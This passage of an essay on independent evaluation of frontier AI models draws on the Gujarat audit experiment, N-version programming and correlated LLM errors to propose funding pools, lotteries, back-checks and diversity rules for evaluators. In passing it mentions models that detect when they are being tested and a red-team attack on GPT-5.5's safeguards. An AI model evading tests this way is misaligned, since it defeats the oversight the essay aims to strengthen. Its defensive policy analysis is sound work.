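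Delay may be a bigger problem. The consciousness researchers published their results more than two years after their protocol, and over a similar period a developer would probably replace the model under test. The two sides could save time by negotiating the task, scoring rule and form of the table once, then updating only their forecasts for each new model.

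## Who appoints and pays the evaluator: the Gujarat audit experiment

Someone still has to run a jointly designed study, and an evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to report what the developer wants to hear. The best evidence on how to weaken that incentive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

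Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to pollute heavily to file a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

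### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 plants that had to file these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
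- Engineering colleges did back-checks, visiting plants unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they could not win business by being lenient. The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year the colleges also re-measured some of those plants, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

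### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put most of their readings just below the limit:

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates, 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
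| All pollutants, 75% to 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

The true readings from the back-checks did not cluster, which ruled out the possibility that plants had cut their emissions just enough to comply. Without the back-checks, that could have explained the clustering, so the clustering alone would not have proved fraud.

The last row gives the rate of false compliance. Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old system and by 5 under the new one, a fall of about 80%. If the back-checks were right and auditors erred only in the plants' favour, they passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit under the old system and about 14% under the new one. A report of compliance therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one.

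In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that the same firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The reduction was almost entirely in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

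The new audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform, including cleaner equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which parts of the package mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or accept a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win work. And if the fee did not cover the measurements, auditors might skip them no matter who appointed them.

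The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus plausibly caused this, but the researchers also drew new assignments at the start of that year, so the two effects can't be separated. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently been back-checked.

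Higher pay alone probably does not explain the result, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra income either way but were more honest under the new rules.

More frequent inspections did not achieve much by themselves either. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers to the trial's funder, gives preliminary results from a parallel experiment that doubled government inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

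### After the state changed its rules

According to 3ie (2019), which had helped to fund the trial, the regulator's leaders approved a version of the new system in 2012 but did not put it into effect until January 2015. This version included random allocation, preset fees and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

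The trial's results are not evidence of how well the permanent system works, because the trial lasted two years, the researchers assigned the auditors, and the auditors' pay came from funds raised for the study. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Where AI evaluation differs

The plants all wanted low readings, but an AI developer may want a high score to support a danger claim or a low one to avoid delaying a launch. Random assignment and central payment should help in both cases, because they make the evaluator's income depend less on pleasing the developer.

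The Gujarat figures suggest how much an evaluator's wish to please a developer could weaken its alarm as evidence. In the earlier example, an independent outsider's alarm had a likelihood ratio of 3. If that outsider turned 65% of its all-clears into alarms to please a developer that had claimed its model was dangerous, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. If it turned only 14% of them into alarms, the ratio would be about 2.3. Both percentages come from Gujarat's auditors, and nobody has measured the equivalent rates for AI evaluators.

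For AI evaluators, the bonus formula would need a small change so that it ignores the sign of each error before averaging. The Gujarat formula averaged the differences between auditors' readings and back-checks, so a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low. That did little harm in Gujarat, where nearly all the pressure was to report low readings. But under the same formula, an AI evaluator who overstated a model's hacking skill by 20 points and understated its biology skill by 20 would earn the top rate.

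AI evaluations are easier to recheck than pollution readings in one respect. Pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an old version of a model unchanged, and anyone can regrade a recorded run. If an evaluator has misgraded 20 of 200 runs, a careful back-checker who regrades 40 at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Repeating the runs is less precise, because the same model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. With 40 new runs on tasks that the model solves half the time, chance alone can move the score by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

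But a pollution reading directly measures what the law limits, while a score on a hacking test is only a sign of what the model could do in a real attack. Rerunning the same test would reproduce any fault in it, so some of the AI back-checks would have to use new tasks, and a different team would have to do its own elicitation. Repeating an uplift trial would also cost far more than repeating a pollution reading.

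Gujarat also had far more auditors to draw on than frontier AI does. Its regulator had 42 audit firms available in the first year, and more of them wanted to take part than the new system needed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. These evaluators also specialise, so a lottery to assign a test of a model's biological skills might have only two or three qualified candidates.

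Another difference is that Gujarat's plants were legally required to have an audit. The regulator could close plants that didn't comply or cut off their electricity, yet about three in ten filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants. AI developers can usually refuse an evaluator without risking such penalties, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. Assigning evaluators at random would not stop developers from refusing.

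The fall in emissions also depended on penalties. The regulator threatened plants with closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, which may be why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. More accurate AI evaluations may likewise do little to change developers' behavior if a bad result has no consequences, but the public could still use them to judge whether to believe a danger claim.

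### How developers hire evaluators now

Most AI evaluators depend on developers the way Gujarat's auditors depended on plants before the reform. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators get their funding from both philanthropy and AI companies, and usually work under confidential contracts negotiated with each company. Even government institutes such as AISI need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

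According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Under the contract excerpts it released, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential information.

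Brundage and colleagues point out that even if a developer promises not to tie an auditor's pay to its findings, the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable ones. OpenAI's arrangement with the makers of FrontierMath had a similar weakness, because OpenAI was both their client and the developer of models they tested.

Evaluators also have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers.

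### Proposals for deeper audits and better access

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through queries, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
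| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and major decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of everything relevant, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

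The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026. At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and it could rule out a determined attempt to deceive it only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits.

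None of the levels requires auditors to be assigned at random, though level 3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company, and level 4 calls for several independently selected teams. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, which back-checks the developer but not the auditor. The paper's closest equivalent to a back-check on auditors is a proposed oversight body that would review audit quality and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

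Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors, though they do not endorse a particular one. Insurers could pay, since an insurer that covers the damage from an AI system loses money if an auditor understates the risk. But an insurer has less reason to object when an auditor overstates the risk, because a frightening report can justify a higher premium. Insurers might therefore be better sponsors for tests of a developer's safety claims than for tests of its danger claims.

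Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the second, they also receive substantial information and can see some of the model's internals. At the third, they have full access and can even retrain the model. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Signing the code is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues reported in January that many developers had signed but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The proposal includes no rule for selecting evaluators or re-measuring their results, so a developer could give full access to an evaluator it picked itself.

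Another proposal is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could work for months rather than days, and could notice models the company never intended to submit for testing. But embedding alone does not determine who selects and pays the evaluators, or whether anyone re-measures their results. It could also make them less independent over time. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

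### A common fund and a lottery

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) offers the proposal closest to Gujarat's central pool. Each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period. The plan does not include random assignment or back-checks.

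A common fund protects an evaluator from any one developer, but not from interests that all the developers share. If every contributor wanted to avoid regulation, evaluators might worry that a run of alarming findings would shrink the fund. Gujarat's experiment did not test for this problem, because the plants did not pay into the pool. A levy that companies could not reduce would be safer than voluntary contributions.

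Adding the missing parts would not raise the cost much. If the fund paid for ten level 2 audits a year at $1 million each, and a second team back-checked a fifth of each audit at the same cost per test, the total would be $12 million a year. That is around the lower end of what Koivula and Tlaie expect from a single large company. The cost would probably be higher in practice, because the second team would also have to learn how to test the model.

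The fund could hold a separate lottery for each field, so that a specialist in deception wasn't assigned to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Suppose five evaluators were qualified to test hacking skills. A developer who could choose among them could always pick the most agreeable one, while a lottery would give that evaluator a one in five chance. Developers would probably ask for a right to reject candidates on security grounds. If a developer could reject two of the other four before the draw, the most agreeable evaluator's chance would rise to one in three, so the fund should require reasons for each rejection and have someone else judge them.

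The back-checkers should come from outside the pool, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. University teams or a government institute could do the work if they agreed not to compete for the main audits. Because the field is small, evaluators and back-checkers will often know each other, and some will have worked together. The back-checker should therefore submit its results before seeing the evaluator's, which would make it harder for either to adjust its figures to match.

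The fund would still need the developer's consent, unless a law required the audit. It could at least publish every draw, including those where the developer refused the evaluator or supplied the model too late for a proper test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors reach adverse conclusions when a company denies them access without good reason. That would discourage a developer from hiding a danger. A developer that had exaggerated a danger might not mind such a conclusion, because readers could take its refusal as a sign that the danger was real. When a developer claims a danger and refuses the test, the fund should publish only that nobody outside the company has tested the claim.

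## Evaluator diversity and the errors that separate teams share

A common fund and a lottery would give evaluators less reason to please a developer, but honest evaluators can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, would make software very reliable if the versions failed independently.

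### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. They then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

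Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of them. The shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using two institutions had not prevented them.

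Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had lacked a proper development process, worked on a small problem and tested too little. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional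 experience, and his program's failures still coincided with those of a student who had none.

The critics also cited their own later experiment, in which they found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the programmers little room to differ.

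Knight and Leveson cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs as confirmation. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), the published report of that experiment, lists Knight as an author, so it was not fully independent of the original. But John Kelly, one of the critics, is also an author, which makes the agreement more persuasive.

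### Why separate teams fail together

Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations without settling on one. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and their programmers did name surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Ordinary testing may also remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Hard inputs can cause shared failures even if the teams have nothing else in common. Suppose that each program fails on input x with probability θ(x), and that for any given input the programs fail independently. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two programs both fail is

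E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent over all inputs, the probability that both programs fail would be only (E[θ])². The extra term, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. In fact, both fail on one in 10,000, 100 times as often.

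An AI model may be hard to assess because its dangerous ability appears only in very long runs, or because it detects when it is being tested. Two evaluators would then tend to miss the dangerous abilities of the same models, even if they had no contact. Using different evaluators helps most when the models that are hard for one are easy for another.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

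Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and most of the benefit came from outvoting it. Extra evaluators may likewise be better at exposing one incompetent evaluator than at catching an error that most of them share.

Teams that share their data can also reach different answers. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of professional footballers and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin, to 2.93. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained much of the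 variation.

An outsider who reanalyses a developer's data could therefore reach a different conclusion, so agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one analyst's choices. But reanalysis doesn't protect against faulty data. All 29 teams used the same ratings of skin tone, made from photographs, and errors in those ratings would have affected every team.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

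Evaluators use language models to grade answers and review transcripts, as CAISI does when it looks for cheating. Two evaluators with separate staff may therefore still share errors from their models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. Models used as graders also gave weaker models too much credit, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

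*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of evaluators, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

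A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Using different models makes failures more independent, but varying the prompts helps very little. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that fully independent failures would have brought, compared with 27% when all three came from the same model. Using different prompts instead of the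 same one raised the figure only from 41% to 44%. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed. Tests for dangerous capabilities may have the same problem if they probe the limits of what a model can do.

An evaluator can also look for models that differ in how they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this by compressing the responses of 38 models in pairs, since texts that share patterns take up much less space when compressed together than separately. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also tended to share fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks, but the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning). Where tasks with known answers exist, an evaluator would do better to count shared errors directly.

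### What AI evaluators have in common

The label "third-party tested" covers several kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes three purposes in its report on outside assessments. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them with the same prompts and scoring. In what the report calls robustness, the outsider chooses its own methods. In supplementation, the outsider adds expertise or staff to the developer's internal testing.

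Rerunning a test can expose a programming error or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt, but it repeats any fault in the test's design unless the evaluator also reviews the design separately. The Forum acknowledges that agreement between different methods strengthens confidence. Every outside report should therefore state whether its author reran a test, reviewed its design, or used a different method.

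Advice on elicitation can make tests both better and more alike. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI says it gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI argues that a poorly equipped test can miss a capability altogether. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the software running it preserved the important parts of earlier work during a long run.

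That is a good reason to accept the advice, but evaluators who rely on it will tend to miss whatever OpenAI has missed. An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing the model in both Codex and a setup it developed before reading the guidance, and reporting both scores. If the model completes a task without cheating in either setup, it has the ability, even if it does poorly in the other. Choosing the higher of two noisy scores will overstate the ability somewhat, so the evaluator should rerun the better setup on new tasks.

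An evaluator that uses a developer's tools can still reach a result the developer doesn't want. According to OpenAI, AISI used Codex to build software for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a method that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. But this result does not show how the safeguards would have handled requests chosen by someone else.

Evaluators have other things in common besides advice:

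| Shared by evaluators | Example | Possible common error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and CAISI have all used or reported ExploitBench | Models have seen descriptions of the public flaws |
| Software | METR now runs its tests on Inspect, a framework that AISI created | A bug changes both organisations' scores |
| Contractor | The security company Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic | A faulty test network misleads both developers |
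| Funder | Open Philanthropy backed both the forecasting project on AI risk and OpenMined's work on secure enclaves | Several groups neglect questions that the funder overlooks |
| Former employer | METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and AISI's Geoffrey Irving both once worked at OpenAI | Staff bring the same assumptions about what to test |

These links show where errors could spread, but they aren't evidence that any have. Some sharing is also useful, because more people may notice bugs in software that many organisations use, and a common benchmark lets readers compare results.

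### Kimi K3: one test or two?

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published one week after the model's release, found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking. On ExploitBench, it did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

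The institutes published a single set of results under both names and did not say which of them ran which parts, so a reader should count the assessment as one test.

Working together still lets staff at each institute catch the other's mistakes before publication, and it may help them finish within a week. The assessment also used two different tasks, so a fault in ExploitBench would not explain the result on The Last Ones. But any problem with the institutes' access to the model could have affected both tasks. The institutes wrote that the way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited them to a selective set of tests.

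Moonshot planned to release the model's weights four days later, which would have made a second test much easier. Each institute could have downloaded the model, chosen its own tasks and settings, and published a hash of its results before seeing the other's. Even ten more attempts on the same network would have reduced the error due to chance, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But only a different network could have revealed a fault in The Last Ones.

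### When a weaker evaluator is worth more

One objection to seeking diverse evaluators is that some will be worse, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that outside methods vary in quality. Whether a weaker but independent evaluator is worth having depends on how much the stronger one copies from other teams.

Suppose a developer with the usual rates has raised the alarm, which brings a reader's belief that the model is dangerous to 43%. A fund can pay for one more evaluation, from either of two evaluators. The stronger one copies the developer's verdict with probability c. Otherwise it judges for itself, and raises the alarm over 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The weaker one always judges for itself, and raises the alarm over 70% of dangerous models and 35% of harmless ones.

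| Second evaluator | Likelihood ratio of a second alarm | Chance of contradicting a false alarm | Reader's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.245 |
| Stronger, c = 0 | 9.5 | 90% | 0.071 |
| Stronger, c = 0.5 | 1.8 | 45% | 0.190 |
| Stronger, c = 0.8 | 1.2 | 18% | 0.227 |
| Weaker, independent | 2.0 | 65% | 0.216 |

The last column is the average squared difference between the reader's final belief and the truth (1 for a dangerous model, 0 for a harmless one), so lower values are better.

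When c is above 43%, agreement from the weaker evaluator is stronger evidence than agreement from the stronger one. But the stronger evaluator is still more useful overall until c reaches about 70%, because its occasional disagreements with the developer lower the reader's belief from 43% to 4%. A fund that wants the best overall judgement should therefore not reject a skilled evaluator for a moderate amount of copying.

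For numerical estimates, such as a score for hacking skill, independence can make up for a lot of noise. Suppose two evaluators' errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ. Replacing one of them with an independent evaluator makes the combined estimate more accurate as long as the newcomer's errors are less than

√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

times as large. At ρ = 0.8 the limit is 3. This assumes that the reader gives the noisier estimate less weight, only a tenth of the total at that limit. If the reader takes a simple average, the limit is about 1.6.

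Poor elicitation breaks the assumption behind this formula because it usually makes scores too low instead of adding random noise. A poorly equipped evaluator might raise the alarm over 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 10, since a model that shows a dangerous ability even in a weak test probably has it. Its all-clear would have a ratio of 0.53, so it would only roughly halve the odds that the model is dangerous. OpenAI is therefore right to worry about weak tests that find nothing, but a test's weakness is no reason to dismiss a danger it does find.

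A fund could also set a minimum standard by having each evaluator reproduce a known result on an older model before using its own methods, much as CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. An evaluator that failed would have to find out why before testing the new model.

### What a diversity requirement could ask for

Requiring "three independent evaluators" would achieve little if all three could use the same benchmark and contractor. A more useful rule would name the differences it wants:

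- *Methods.* At least one evaluator writes its own tasks and develops its own elicitation before seeing the developer's results. This targets the errors that rerunning a test would repeat.
- *Funders.* No single company or foundation pays for all the evaluators, since rules on appointment and pay cannot remove a bias that every evaluator shares with one funder.
- *Prior views.* At least one evaluator has publicly doubted the danger claim. The many-analysts study gives little reason to expect that prior views alone will change an analysis, so this matters most where evaluators have to make judgement calls.
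- *Countries.* At least one evaluator works for a government with a different interest in the result. Geography alone is a poor guide, as Knight and Leveson's two universities showed.

Each evaluator could declare its tasks, software, contractors, funders, any help from the developer, and its staff's recent employers. Someone independent of the evaluators would then check the declarations for overlaps. This would take little effort, but it cannot reveal assumptions that evaluators do not know they share.

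A direct check of independence is to give the evaluators cases with known answers and see whether they make the same mistakes. The cases could be recorded runs, or models deliberately trained to have a hidden ability. If two evaluators make F₁ and F₂ errors on T cases, and their errors are independent, they should share about F₁F₂/T errors, the calculation Nogueira and colleagues used for programs. For example, independent evaluators who make 12 and 10 errors on 100 cases should share about one. Six shared errors would occur by chance only about once in 8,000 such comparisons.

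Some of that overlap may come from hard cases rather than from shared tools or advice, so a high count does not prove that anyone broke the rules. Measuring the overlap separately for easy and hard cases would help distinguish these causes. But readers should discount the evaluators' agreement whatever caused the shared errors.

No check of this kind can establish that joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two evaluators each missed 1% of dangerous models and their errors were independent, both would miss the same model in one case out of 10,000. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, they would have to test about 30,000 dangerous models without a joint miss, far more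 than evaluators will ever have.
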